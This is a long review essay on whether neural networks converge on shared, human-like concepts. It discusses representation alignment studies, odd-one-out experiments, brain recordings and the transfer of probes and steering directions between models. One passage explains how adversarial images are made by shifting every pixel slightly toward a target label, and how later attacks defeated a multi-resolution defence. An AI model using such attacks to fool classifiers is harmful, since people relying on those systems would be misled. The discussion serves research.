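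This argument seems to me to work better for entropy than for energy, because collisions conserve energy however anyone divides up the states. Dogs are a harder case, because whether an observer does best to treat a dog as an animal, a population of cells or a patch of warmth depends heavily on the observer's size, senses and purposes.

Physical theories for different scales don't always fit together smoothly. Ray optics, for example, predicts infinitely bright light where rays focus, so physicists need wave optics to describe the light there. A network trained only on quantum simulations, or only on the large-scale distribution of galaxies, might therefore develop concepts with no counterpart in photographs. A network trained on data from all scales might then learn a patchwork of representations, each suited to one scale. This is still a conjecture, but experiments could test it.

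Researchers select the models as well as the data. Huh and colleagues concede that researchers prefer human-like systems, and this preference could lead researchers to keep designs that represent things in human ways and abandon the others. Hardware can have a similar effect, because researchers favour designs that run well on the chips they have. Convergence among the remaining models would then partly reflect these choices.

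*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words, for which they have more data, than about rare ones. The results suggest that four times as many occurrences of a word would halve the error, which is the usual square-root rate for statistical estimates. This makes agreement about common concepts such as dogs less surprising, but the shared target of those estimates could still come from either the world or the way people write about it.

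### What the learner contributes

Two networks can compute the same function but represent inputs differently. Suppose one layer multiplies a number by a, the next multiplies the result by b, and the task requires ab = 4. Setting a = 1 and b = 4 gives the same output as setting a = 2 and b = 2, but the number passed between the layers is twice as large in the second case. When representations have many dimensions, the same freedom can change which inputs are represented close together.

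*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) first proved that noise in training can remove this freedom, and Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain the proof step by step in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. Networks usually learn by *stochastic gradient descent*, which uses a small random batch of examples to estimate the gradient, a list of suggested changes to each weight. Because the examples contain noise, the gradient keeps fluctuating even after the network reaches the best possible solution.

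To a first approximation, these fluctuations act like an extra penalty on the average squared size of the gradient. In the example, this average is proportional to a² + b², which is 17 when a = 1 and b = 4, and 8 when both are 2. Training therefore favours the balanced solution, although both are equally accurate.

The theorem covers deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply vectors by matrices. The two networks can have different widths, depths and starting points. They can also receive different forms of the same inputs, related by a reversible linear transformation. This is a simple model of images and text. At any minimum of the training loss plus the noise penalty, every hidden layer of one network has the same kernel as every hidden layer of the other, apart from an overall scaling.

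None of the pressures that Huh and colleagues proposed contributes to this result. The networks have only one task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so capacity and simplicity can't explain which one the networks learn. The result also shows that layers can have a perfect similarity score while doing little meaningful computation. Ziyin and Chuang give this as part of the reason the intermediate layers are all alike.

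The theorem doesn't hold under several conditions found in ordinary training. One is *weight decay*, which penalises large weights. Roughly, noise penalises large activations, which can be the same in both networks, but weight decay penalises the weights, which have to differ to undo the different forms of the input. The networks also stop matching if each one's data contains features that the other's lacks, as photographs and captions do. Without noise, differences between the networks' starting points persist. So the theorem identifies one possible cause of convergence, but real networks don't meet its conditions.

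The learner can't be the whole explanation. The theorem assumes that both networks see the same underlying examples and have the same targets, and Ziyin and Chuang cite an experiment in which models trained on unrelated data did not align. More plausibly, training noise determines which representation a network learns of structure that the data already contains. Roeder and colleagues showed that models with equal predictions can still stretch their vectors differently, and noise might help explain why they often don't. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves a related result for a simple linear network, but results from trained networks outside the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of its predictions.

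Learning step by step may also limit which patterns networks can find. One reader of *The Plan* argues that gradient descent can build a complicated solution only by adding small parts that each reduce the error. Finding a solution with 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place would take time exponential in 1,000, but only exponential in 50 if training could build it in useful pieces of at most 50 parts. Networks trained this way could then agree partly because they all miss the same patterns.

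Bangachev and colleagues propose how the data and the learner might combine to produce convergence. In their model, each input has a few attributes out of a very large number, and a network represents the input roughly as a weighted sum of directions, one for each of its attributes. The attributes are the same for every network, but the directions and weights can differ.

Suppose each photograph has four attributes, and a network measures the similarity of two photographs by adding the squared weights of the attributes they share. One pair of photographs shares the first three attributes, and another pair shares only the last. A network that gives every attribute a weight of 0.5 gives the pairs similarities of 0.75 and 0.25. A network with weights of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 gives them similarities of 0.96 and 0.04. Both networks place the first pair closer together, but the distances differ,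 much as Gröger and colleagues found. If the weights differ too much between networks, even the order can change.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea by using sparse autoencoders to extract attributes from the representations of many models. These features often matched across images and text better than the original vectors did. This suggests that some of the shared structure is a list of attributes and that linear encoding makes it visible. But the theoretical model assumes that the correct attributes for each input don't depend on the learner, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is supposed to explain why that would be true.

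### Convergent but perhaps not natural

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* agrees that learners converge but argues that this doesn't show that the world alone determines their concepts. Computation uses resources in every physical mind, so all such minds benefit from compressing what they observe. An apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but its position and momentum are often enough to predict what it will do. The post therefore predicts that a very wide range of minds, including animals and video codecs, will represent objects.

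Other concepts are shared only by learners with more in common. On this view, aliens living under the same physics would probably discover arithmetic and geometry. If they were also about our size and lived in similar surroundings, they would probably have concepts such as container, tool and obstacle. If they studied Earth or learned from human data, we could expect them to understand chairs, money and promises. Present AI systems learn from human data, so they are poor evidence about which concepts learners without it would form.

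The post treats natural latents as one important source of convergence among several, so convergence alone can't show that the world determines a concept. It also notes that image classifiers can stop agreeing with people about apples when someone deliberately alters the image. The practical worry is that concepts shared only in a narrow range of conditions might diverge when a powerful system relies on them.

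One reader of the post objects that nearly every mind faces the pressures that matter, and that the claim would be too weak to be interesting if learners had to share more than these. The reader expects minds with different senses to converge on many of the same abstractions, and says the post doesn't clearly explain how a concept could be convergent without being natural.

Two learners could share a concept because of their eyes. Hues form a ring with no natural place to divide it, but learners whose eyes are especially sensitive to the same few hues might still divide it in the same places. A learner with different eyes could predict the next hue just as well without that concept.

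Another exchange in the comments is about whether concepts are clusters. One reader points out that colours that cluster tightly in one colour space may be spread out in another, so objective clusters would need an objectively correct space. The reply is that natural abstractions research avoids this problem by using information instead of distance. For example, if dots from two sources form clusters and a smooth, reversible distortion then hides them, an observer who finds the rule that generated the dots can still estimate which source each dot came from. This works when the data contains a hidden variable of the right kind, but it doesn't show that most human concepts correspond to one.

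*Abstractions are not Natural* attributes shared abstractions almost entirely to similarities between the systems that use them. A system with a black-and-white camera may never form the concept of blue. Goals also affect which concepts a system forms. In the post's example, an agent can change the colours of pixels on a six-by-six board. If it scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" are useful to it. An otherwise identical agent that scores points for a white rim and a black centre will divide the board differently. The post argues that if the natural abstraction hypothesis requires similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, it amounts to little more than the claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

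In a detailed reply, one commenter accepts only the condition that the systems must interact with mostly the same environment. The commenter expects differences in senses to matter less as systems become more capable. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, for example, but they came to use both concepts once they had the technology. If different goals or constraints stopped generally capable systems from converging, the commenter says, that would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. An agent that only ever plays one small game would not be a fair test because it isn't generally capable.

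Another reader suggests putting both agents on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other, so each would have a reason to learn how the other divides the board. Similarly, AI systems that predict human behaviour could learn many of our concepts because people are part of their environment, even if those concepts would be useless in a world without people.

### What a shared representation is about

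Even strong agreement between networks doesn't establish what their representations stand for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a problem from the philosophy of mind that Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state is active when a network is shown a dog, but also when it is shown a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't determine whether the state represents dogs and sometimes misrepresents a horse as a dog, or correctly represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light".

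Kernel comparisons have the same limitation, since they only measure how patterns of activity relate to inputs. Two networks might agree because both represent dogs, or because both represent the kind of picture that people take of dogs. The two possibilities would give nearly the same scores on ordinary photographs, so more comparisons of the usual kind can't tell the world explanation from the data explanation.

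Landau and Keren suggest looking at function instead. In theories that tie content to function, what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it and on what made that use successful. Some versions require a history of biological evolution, which would exclude AI systems, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows learning and feedback to play the same role. Researchers would then need to trace how later parts of a network use a supposed dog representation and determine whether the network succeeds because it tracks dogs.

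Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations align but reject the Platonic explanation as unmotivated. They object that "reality" in Huh and colleagues' theory is a probability distribution over events, which is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This seems partly a matter of wording, because the distribution determines a PMI kernel, which a model's kernel can match. Still, the objection shows that the theory needs to say what it would mean to know the distribution.

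*Reality and Practice* also accepts the convergence but attributes it to human practice. People use pictures and words together, within limits set by the physical world, and models learn from the results. Because practices change, the paper describes the shared geometry as a snapshot of one moment. If that is right, models trained on text and images from different periods should have different representations where human practice has changed, even if the physics has not.

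### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the world, the data and the learner one at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a concept, such as "dog", if it is the whole explanation for that concept.

| What researchers change | If the world fixes the concept | If human data fixes it | If the learner fixes it |
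|---|---|---|---|
| Machines collect the data, with unfamiliar sensors and no human selection or labels | The concept still forms | It changes or disappears | It still forms |
| A very different learning method reaches equally good predictions on the same data | The concept still forms | It still forms | It changes or disappears |
| A simulated world has different underlying structure, with the same learner and rules for recording | The concept follows the new structure | It follows the recording rules | It stays much the same |

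Existing studies only approximate these experiments. The models of molecules come closest to the first, but scientists still chose the molecules and the quantities to predict. The ResNet result is a small version of the second, and the representation changed. For the third, researchers could build simulated worlds like the kennel and the beach, where they know the correct concept in advance and can alter how strongly it connects the observations. Untrained networks can also resemble one another, so comparing them would show how much agreement exists before any learning.

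The answer may differ between concepts. The concept of a solid object might survive all three changes, while the concept of money might disappear if the data doesn't involve people. A neighbour score averaged over a thousand photographs would hide these differences, so researchers should test concepts individually. They could check whether a variable read from each network satisfies mediation and redundancy, and whether the variables from different networks determine one another.

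A failure to converge counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis only if both learners are capable enough, and a defender could always say that one of them wasn't. Researchers would therefore need to define "capable enough" in advance. If they use tests of human knowledge, they will select learners that already have human concepts. A fairer test would measure how well each learner predicts new raw observations with a given amount of computation.

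## Whether the shared representations contain human concepts

Testing whether networks share concepts with people requires separate experiments from testing whether they share concepts with one another, and the answer depends on what counts as having a concept.

The least demanding test is whether a probe can *decode* the concept from a network's representation, which shows only that the representation contains the information. A stricter test is whether the network *uses* the concept, so that changing that part of the representation changes the output to match, as when Cheng and colleagues swapped one country for another inside a language model. The most demanding test is whether the concept *keeps its human boundaries* in unfamiliar cases, so that a hairless dog still counts as a dog and a fur coat does not. An instruction to protect children depends on those boundaries, because a powerful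 system will meet situations unlike anything in its training data.

### The odd-one-out task

Researchers compare choices because they cannot read a person's representation of a dog as a vector. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together as food when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine.

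Most studies use THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects for which 12,340 people made about 4.7 million choices online. To turn the choices into a representation, researchers give each object a list of numbers, none negative and most of them zero, and adjust the lists until they predict what people chose. If w stands for an object's list, the predicted probability that people pair objects i and j and reject k is

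exp(wᵢ · wⱼ) / [exp(wᵢ · wⱼ) + exp(wᵢ · wₖ) + exp(wⱼ · wₖ)]

Suppose the lists have only two entries, one for food and one for drink. Tomato scores 1 for food and 0 for drink, milk and wine score 1 for both, and table scores 0 for both. When the three objects are tomato, milk and table, the formula gives a 58% chance that people pair tomato with milk. Replacing table with wine lowers that chance to 21%, and milk and wine become the most likely pair at 58%. For the real data, one version of the method found 66 dimensions, including "metallic" and "weapon-related".

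A network can also be tested on picking the odd one out of three objects. Researchers ask a language model directly for its choice. For a vision model, they take the inner product of each pair of object vectors and reject the object outside the pair with the largest product. Guessing would match people's choices 33.3% of the time. Because people often disagree with one another, even a perfect model of human choices would match them only about 67 to 69% of the time.

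### Language models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices from models and fitted dimensions to them in the same way. According to Ramidi and Scharp, the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both long superseded. This again gave 66 dimensions, which people could interpret as properties such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern", and the objects clustered much as they do for people. The method favours dimensions that are easy to name because it allows each object only a few properties. The match between the models' dimensions and people's is therefore better evidence than the fact that the models' dimensions are easy to name.

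Predicting individual choices is harder. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open image-and-text model, on 453,642 triplets. The models agreed with people 37 to 41% of the time when they answered immediately, and 52 to 55% when they reasoned first. The higher scores are a little over halfway between chance and the ceiling of 68.7%. The models evidently had information about human similarity judgments that they didn't use when answering quickly.

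E and colleagues then trained the models on the human dimensions. For each triplet, they found the dimension whose removal most changed the predicted human choice, had a language model write an explanation based on it, and trained Qwen on both the explanation and the choice. Agreement rose to between 56 and 57%. Just naming the decisive dimension in the prompt didn't help, and it lowered the smallest model's score from 53.4 to 49.0%. The instruction may have disrupted the model's reasoning, or a model may represent what "metallic" means without giving it the same weight as people do.

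### Capability and agreement with people

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that networks become more alike as they become more capable, but their agreement with people follows a less regular pattern. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that the size and architecture of vision models had essentially no effect on this agreement, while the training data and objective mattered much more. The models represented food and animals well but did poorly on sports-related objects and on royal objects, such as crowns and thrones, which look nothing alike but are connected by a social institution.

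*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open language models on 128 object words. Larger models agreed more with people. The correlation between size and agreement was 0.45, and the correlation between scores on a broad reasoning benchmark and agreement was 0.74. But when the researchers considered all the models' features together, the strongest predictor was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and size explained nothing further. Results for 213 emotion words were similar.

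Instruction tuning might bring a model's concepts closer to ours, or it might only make the model better at answering the question. Two other results in the study are harder to explain by that skill. Several open models agreed with people more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did, despite having much lower benchmark scores. FastText's agreement with people was also notably high, though it is a far smaller system that gives each word one fixed vector and can't follow instructions. Much of what language models share with people on this test may therefore come from simple patterns in how people use words.

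Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained on language alone matched people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on sensory and motor ones. A model could thus share what people say about a rose without sharing much of what they know from smelling one.

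### Dimensions that only look the same

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied which properties an image classifier shares with people. They used VGG-16, an old network that cognitive scientists still often use, to generate 20 million choices over 24,102 images of the THINGS objects. They reduced these choices to 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. Many of the network's dimensions seemed familiar, such as food, technology, roundness and green.

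Across all objects, the network's similarities had a correlation of 0.55 with the human ones. The best-matched pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80, and the other pairs declined gradually. People relied mostly on what an object is or what it is for, while the network relied much more on how it looks, or on a mixture of the two. Four other networks had the same bias, although it was weaker in CLIP, the model trained with captions.

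Mahner and colleagues made heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced each dimension, and used an image generator to produce pictures that scored as high as possible on it. Both of these standard interpretability methods seemed to confirm the labels. The extent of the mismatch became clear only when the researchers looked for images that scored very differently for people and for the network. On the network's "animal" dimension, some animals scored very low, while cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high, perhaps because they often appear in photographs of animals. A probe could decode something like "animal" from this network, but its boundaries would differ from those of the human concept.

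In a sizable share of triplets, the network picked the same odd one out as people did, but the dimensions whose removal would have changed the choice were different. An odd-one-out score can therefore overstate how much a network and a person have in common.

### Retraining vision models on human judgements

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) separated odd-one-out judgements by three kinds of triplet: objects from broadly different categories, objects from a single category, and two images of one class with one of another.

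| Judgement | Models before retraining | Models after retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of one class, one of another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models' scores can exceed the rate of agreement among people because the correct answer is whatever most participants chose, and individuals often disagree with the majority.

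Before retraining, many of the models could tell classes apart about as well as people, but the worst was barely better than chance on broad categories. One classifier placed lizards near plants and fruit that had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. This fits the finding of Gröger and colleagues that networks are more alike in which items they place close together than in the similarities among all items. Google's general-purpose models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as, or slightly better than, the stronger vision models.

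For the retraining, Muttenthaler and colleagues first learned a linear transformation, plus a shift, that made a large vision model's similarities predict human choices. This step alone raised the model's accuracy on THINGS to 61.7%, against a ceiling of 66.7%. They then used the adjusted model to label ten million triplets of ordinary photographs and trained other models on the labels. The success of the linear step suggests that much of the information was already in the network but weighted wrongly for predicting human choices, as when one model stretches an axis that another leaves alone.

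Retraining on human judgements moved the models' representations of lizards towards those of other animals. It also made the vision models much more similar to one another, so the judgements supplied a common structure that ordinary training had not. This counts against the idea that the networks were arriving at human categories by themselves, at least at the broadest level.

The human structure was also useful. When the models had to learn a new class from a single labelled example, retraining improved 32 of 40 results. It also raised accuracy on a set of difficult natural photographs by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains may suggest that human categories aren't arbitrary, but people chose the labels in these tests too, so a model that organises images as people do has a head start. A fairer comparison would use a task that doesn't depend on human labels, such as predicting how an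 object will move.

### Categories and typical members

People treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and psychologists have collected such typicality ratings since the 1970s. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models on three classic datasets with 1,049 items in 34 categories. They grouped each model's word vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored the match on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.45 with vectors from their input layer and about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. Earlier systems that gave each word one fixed vector did about as well as modern models.

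The models matched human judgments of typicality less well. Shani and colleagues measured how closely the vector for an item, such as "robin", aligned with the vector for its category, "bird", and compared the resulting ranking with human ratings. Most models had correlations below 0.2, while BERT reached 0.38. The layers that best separated the categories generally did worse on typicality than the input layer. The study didn't ask the models to judge typicality, so it shows only that one simple comparison of vectors doesn't recover it, not that the models can't judge it.

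Models and humans could also share a natural latent and still disagree about typicality. If "bird" is such a latent, it determines whether something is a bird but not how typical a bird it is. The partial match between human categories and clusters in a model's vectors is more relevant, although the model may not use the clusters that an algorithm finds.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress more efficiently than people but lose meaning as a result. Their measure adds two terms. The first is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is, which is one bit for eight animals in two groups of four. The second is the average squared distance of the items' vectors from the centre of their category. Human categories scored worse than the models' clusters, but the clustering algorithm works by making those distances small. This gives it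 an advantage over any grouping that people made for other reasons, so I don't think we can learn much from the result about why human concepts differ.

### Brain recordings

Brain recordings provide evidence that brains and models contain similar information, but not yet decisive evidence that they share concepts. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. In 22 of them, researchers showed a person and a model the same material, trained a linear map from the model's representation to the brain's responses, and reported how well it predicted new responses. Larger models usually scored better, which the reviewers take as support for the Platonic hypothesis. In one of the studies, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones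 of the same dimensions and found that the benefit of scale shrank or even reversed, because longer vectors give a linear map more variables to predict from. Another study found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly a child's exposure, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. For objects, Du and colleagues found that their models' dimensions corresponded well to activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's similarity judgements in vision and in language agree, and that they correspond to activity in high-level visual areas. These results don't settle whether models contain human concepts, because a linear map can find information whether or not the model uses it, and ordinary stimuli don't test the boundaries of a concept.

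### Adversarial images

An image classifier may label a photograph an apple, as a person would, but label it a toaster with high confidence after someone changes each pixel by an amount too small to notice. To make such an *adversarial image*, an attacker calculates how each pixel value affects the score for "toaster" and shifts every value slightly in the direction that raises it. An ordinary input image has about 150,000 of these values, so changes that each add only 0.0001 to the score add 15 in total.

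*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes this as a sign that the classifier learned a different concept from ours, one that agrees with ours on natural photographs but soon diverges when images are optimised to change the classifier's output. The two concepts also diverge without an attacker, when someone searches for the image that the classifier scores as most apple-like. Mahner and colleagues got recognisable pictures from a similar search, but their image generator had learned to produce natural-looking images, which kept the search away from images on which the concepts differ.

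The post's main example of a remedy is the work of Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan (2024), who gave a classifier the same image at several resolutions at once and required its answer to be consistent across them. This might help because coarser versions average neighboring pixels, so if an attack brightens one pixel and darkens the next, the two changes cancel. The attacker has to alter larger shapes to change the answer at every resolution.

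The attacks that still worked looked meaningful to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and left the white parts as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it colored the elephant green and added spikes. The post concludes that human-like concepts of mountains and elephants are convergent for networks trained on internet images, but only if the network's design makes it treat different scales consistently.

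That conclusion may be too strong. Jie Zhang and colleagues later designed attacks specifically for this classifier and removed most of its robustness without making larger changes to the pixels. So the classifier's boundaries had moved closer to human ones in the directions that standard attacks explore, but other small changes could still fool it. Even so, the example shows that design can affect which concept a network learns from the same photographs, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the world alone determines what it learns.

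### Chess concepts that people lacked

A machine might also have a useful concept that people don't. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only the directions that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a second network could learn from examples.

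Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four improved. The sample is small, and practice may account for some of the gain, but the result suggests that top players can learn from a machine something that had not become standard in centuries of human chess.

This is mixed evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The grandmasters' improvement fits Wentworth's view that minds can share abstractions even if some minds don't use all of them. But it also means that an AI can have concepts that people don't already have. Schut and colleagues excluded concepts that the second network couldn't learn, so we can't infer from the experiment how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond human players. A grandmaster could also choose the right move without applying the concept to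 exactly the same positions as AlphaZero.

### Few examples and readable features

Besides agreement between networks, Wentworth and Lorell cited how quickly babies learn words and how much of a network's structure people can interpret.

Babies can learn a word from too few examples to find its meaning by elimination alone. Twenty toys can be divided into those called "dog" and the rest in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. Each labelled example rules out half of them, so three examples still leave 131,072. A child who learns the word from three examples must already have a short list of likely meanings, and so must the adult who taught it. This is strong evidence that people share concepts before they share words. But people also share a brain design, a body and an upbringing among other people, so we can't infer much about machines from this. The one-example tests of Muttenthaler and colleagues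 are a closer equivalent for machines. Networks did better on these tests after learning from human judgements, which suggests that their original short list differed slightly from ours.

Interpretable features are evidence about what networks represent, but researchers notice the features they can name. They label a dog detector and report it in a paper, but a neuron like the one Olah and colleagues found, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, is easier to overlook. Suppose that a network has 1,000 features, that people can name 200 of them, and that 150 of those also occur in a second network. The match is 75% among the named features, but it could be anywhere from 15% to 95% across the whole network, depending on how many of the other 800 also occur in the second.

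Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing features at random and reporting the ones they can't interpret. Mahner and colleagues partly did this by comparing all of the network's dimensions with all of the human ones, using raters who didn't know which were which. The raters found the network's dimensions harder to interpret. But every object in the study had an ordinary English name, so a machine concept that groups those objects in an unfamiliar way could easily have gone unnoticed.

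## Moving probes and steering directions from one model to another

If two models' representations of concepts differ only by a change of coordinates, a tool built for one model should work on the other once researchers find that change. Researchers have tried this with probes and with *steering directions*, which are vectors added to a model's internal state to push its output toward a concept.

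### Translating a direction

Researchers run models A and B on the same texts and record both internal states. They then fit a map that predicts B's state from A's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Here M is a matrix and b is a fixed shift. An unrestricted matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, but a rotation can't, so it works only if angles and relative lengths already match in the two models. Roeder and colleagues proved that even identical predictions guarantee only a linear map between the models, so success in transferring concepts with a rotation is more surprising.

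Suppose a map from model A's states to model B's multiplies each state by a matrix M and then adds a constant shift. A steering direction d is a difference between two states, so the shift cancels and the direction becomes M d in B. Probes need a different rule. Suppose both models store a dog's size and the brightness of the light as two numbers, but B's number for size is ten times as large as A's. A push that adds 1 to each number in A corresponds to a push of (10, 1) in B, but a probe that adds the two numbers in A needs the weights (0.1, 1) in B to give the same score. In general, researchers fit a second map from B back to A and multiply the probe by the transpose of that map's matrix. If the map is a rotation, both rules give the same vector.

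The test should use concepts left out when fitting the map, since a flexible map could otherwise succeed by memorising where each word goes. Researchers also try random directions, and maps fitted to mismatched pairs, to see how much any steering vector of the same size would change the model's output.

Steering is a stricter test than similarity or probing. If a transferred direction makes B answer "elephant" instead of "dog", B's later layers must respond to that direction. B might still not rely on it in ordinary use, because strong steering can produce internal states that no normal input would.

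### Small and large models of one family

The first results came from closely related models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between the models in several pairs, including the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They fitted both directions at once and penalised any difference between a state and the result of mapping it to the other model and back.

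They then tried to make each Gemma model answer English prompts in another language. The steering direction was the average state on text in that language minus the average state on English text. The table shows how many replies were in the intended language.

| Language | 9B model, own direction | 9B model, direction from 2B | 2B model, own direction | 2B model, direction from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
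| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |

German carried over almost perfectly, while Czech failed both ways. Languages that are more common on the web generally did better. This may be because the models agree more about common languages, or because Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on mostly English web text, which contained little Greek or Czech. In the French row, oddly, the larger model responded far better to the borrowed direction than to its own. The receiver's own direction, the usual yardstick in these studies, therefore isn't always the best one available.

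Other tests gave mixed results too. In a pair of smaller models, a probe carried from one to the other was about as accurate as a probe trained on the second model. Directions for following formatting instructions carried over much less well. Chen and colleagues suspect that the maps handled chat formatting badly, because the special markers that separate chat turns never appear in ordinary web text. Chen and colleagues also found that features that depend on a sentence's structure, such as the last comma in a list, carried over fairly consistently. Features that depend on its content tended to carry over either well or badly, perhaps because larger models use their extra dimensions for more specific concepts.

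In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) steered the larger Gemma model with directions from the smaller one. Directions for mentioning dogs, writing in capital letters and writing in French all had the intended effect. They propose that each model's features are a lower-dimensional projection of one universal set, but limit the claim to models that share training data and a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

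They also report direct evidence for the universal set, but it is weaker than it looks. They fitted a linear map from the larger model's feature dictionary to the smaller model's and found a total error of about 114, far below the error for random matrices. The smaller model's dictionary has 16,384 directions. If each has length 1, as is usual in such dictionaries, a map that explained nothing would leave an error of √16,384, or 128. The fit also used 3,584 columns, and separately trained dictionaries don't list their features in a matching order. Even with unrelated features, that much flexibility would reduce the error to about √(16,384 − 3,584), or 113. The error for random matrices may have been higher only because those matrices contained larger numbers. The steering results don't depend on this comparison.

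Transfer within a family makes it practical to study a small model first and reuse the probes and steering directions on a large one. But it is weak evidence about why models converge. Two Gemma models share a developer, a tokenizer, a general design and much of their training data, so almost any explanation of convergence predicts that their directions will match.

### Directions across model families

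In November 2026 Murphy and Brostow extended the test to models from different developers. Their method doesn't need examples of text about dogs. They start from u, the output vector that a language model uses to score a word. To find which direction at an earlier layer would most raise the score, they use the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final state changes when each number in the earlier state changes slightly. Averaging this table over many passages of text gives a matrix J, and the word's direction at the earlier layer is

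v = Jᵀ u

They computed these directions for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families, then used a chance-corrected version of CKA to compare the models' tables of similarities between words. Between models from different families, the score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in the late layers, compared with 0.64 for the output vectors alone.

Part of the late-layer score comes from the output vectors, because transformers copy much of their state from layer to layer. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the trained layers with random ones but kept the trained output vectors, the late-layer score fell from 0.78 to 0.57, so the trained layers add about 0.21. Simple statistics about which words occur together explain little of the agreement, since removing them from the tables only lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.72. But the five families learned from similar text, which contains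 many subtler patterns that they could all have picked up. Agreement by this measure also stopped growing at about a billion parameters, which gives little support to the Platonic expectation that models keep converging as they improve.

For the steering test, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tried it on 300 others with different stems. In the late layers, the carried direction made the intended word the receiver's top prediction more than 96% of the time, about as often as the receiver's own direction did. They therefore also compared the two directions' side effects on about 2,500 other words. For example, a push toward "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.72 with a rotation and 0.78 with the best unrestricted linear map, so the rotation reached 92% of the linear map's correlation.

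The 92% doesn't mean that the carried direction was 92% as good as the receiver's own. The two models also have different associations with a word. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own direction for the same word, the side effects correlated at only about 0.45 to 0.5 between models from different families. A carried "dog" direction therefore seems to bring out the receiver's associations with dogs more than the sender's. That is convenient for someone who wants to control the receiver, but it is weaker evidence that both models have exactly the same concept of a dog.

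Murphy and Brostow also studied why a rotation is nearly enough. The linear map's small advantage came mostly from rescaling. After they adjusted for how widely each model's vectors spread along different axes, the rotation's correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.77. They then trained image classifiers with a replacement for normalisation (the rescaling of internal vectors that fixes each model's angles) to test whether normalisation was responsible. The rotation did as well relative to the linear map as before. This doesn't rule out normalisation as a cause, because the replacement also prevents arbitrary stretching.

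### From words to pictures

In the most striking results, a direction from a text model changes what another model reports seeing in an image. Murphy and Brostow gave the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL an image of two dog photographs side by side. Llama-3.1-8B has only processed text. They took the difference between its "elephant" and "dog" directions, rotated it, and added it to the part of Qwen's state that represents the left photograph. Qwen then reported an elephant on the left and still reported a dog on the right. Across many pairs of objects and four source models, one of which had also trained on images, this worked 92% of the time. Qwen's own directions worked every time, and substituting a real photograph of the new object worked 90% of the time.

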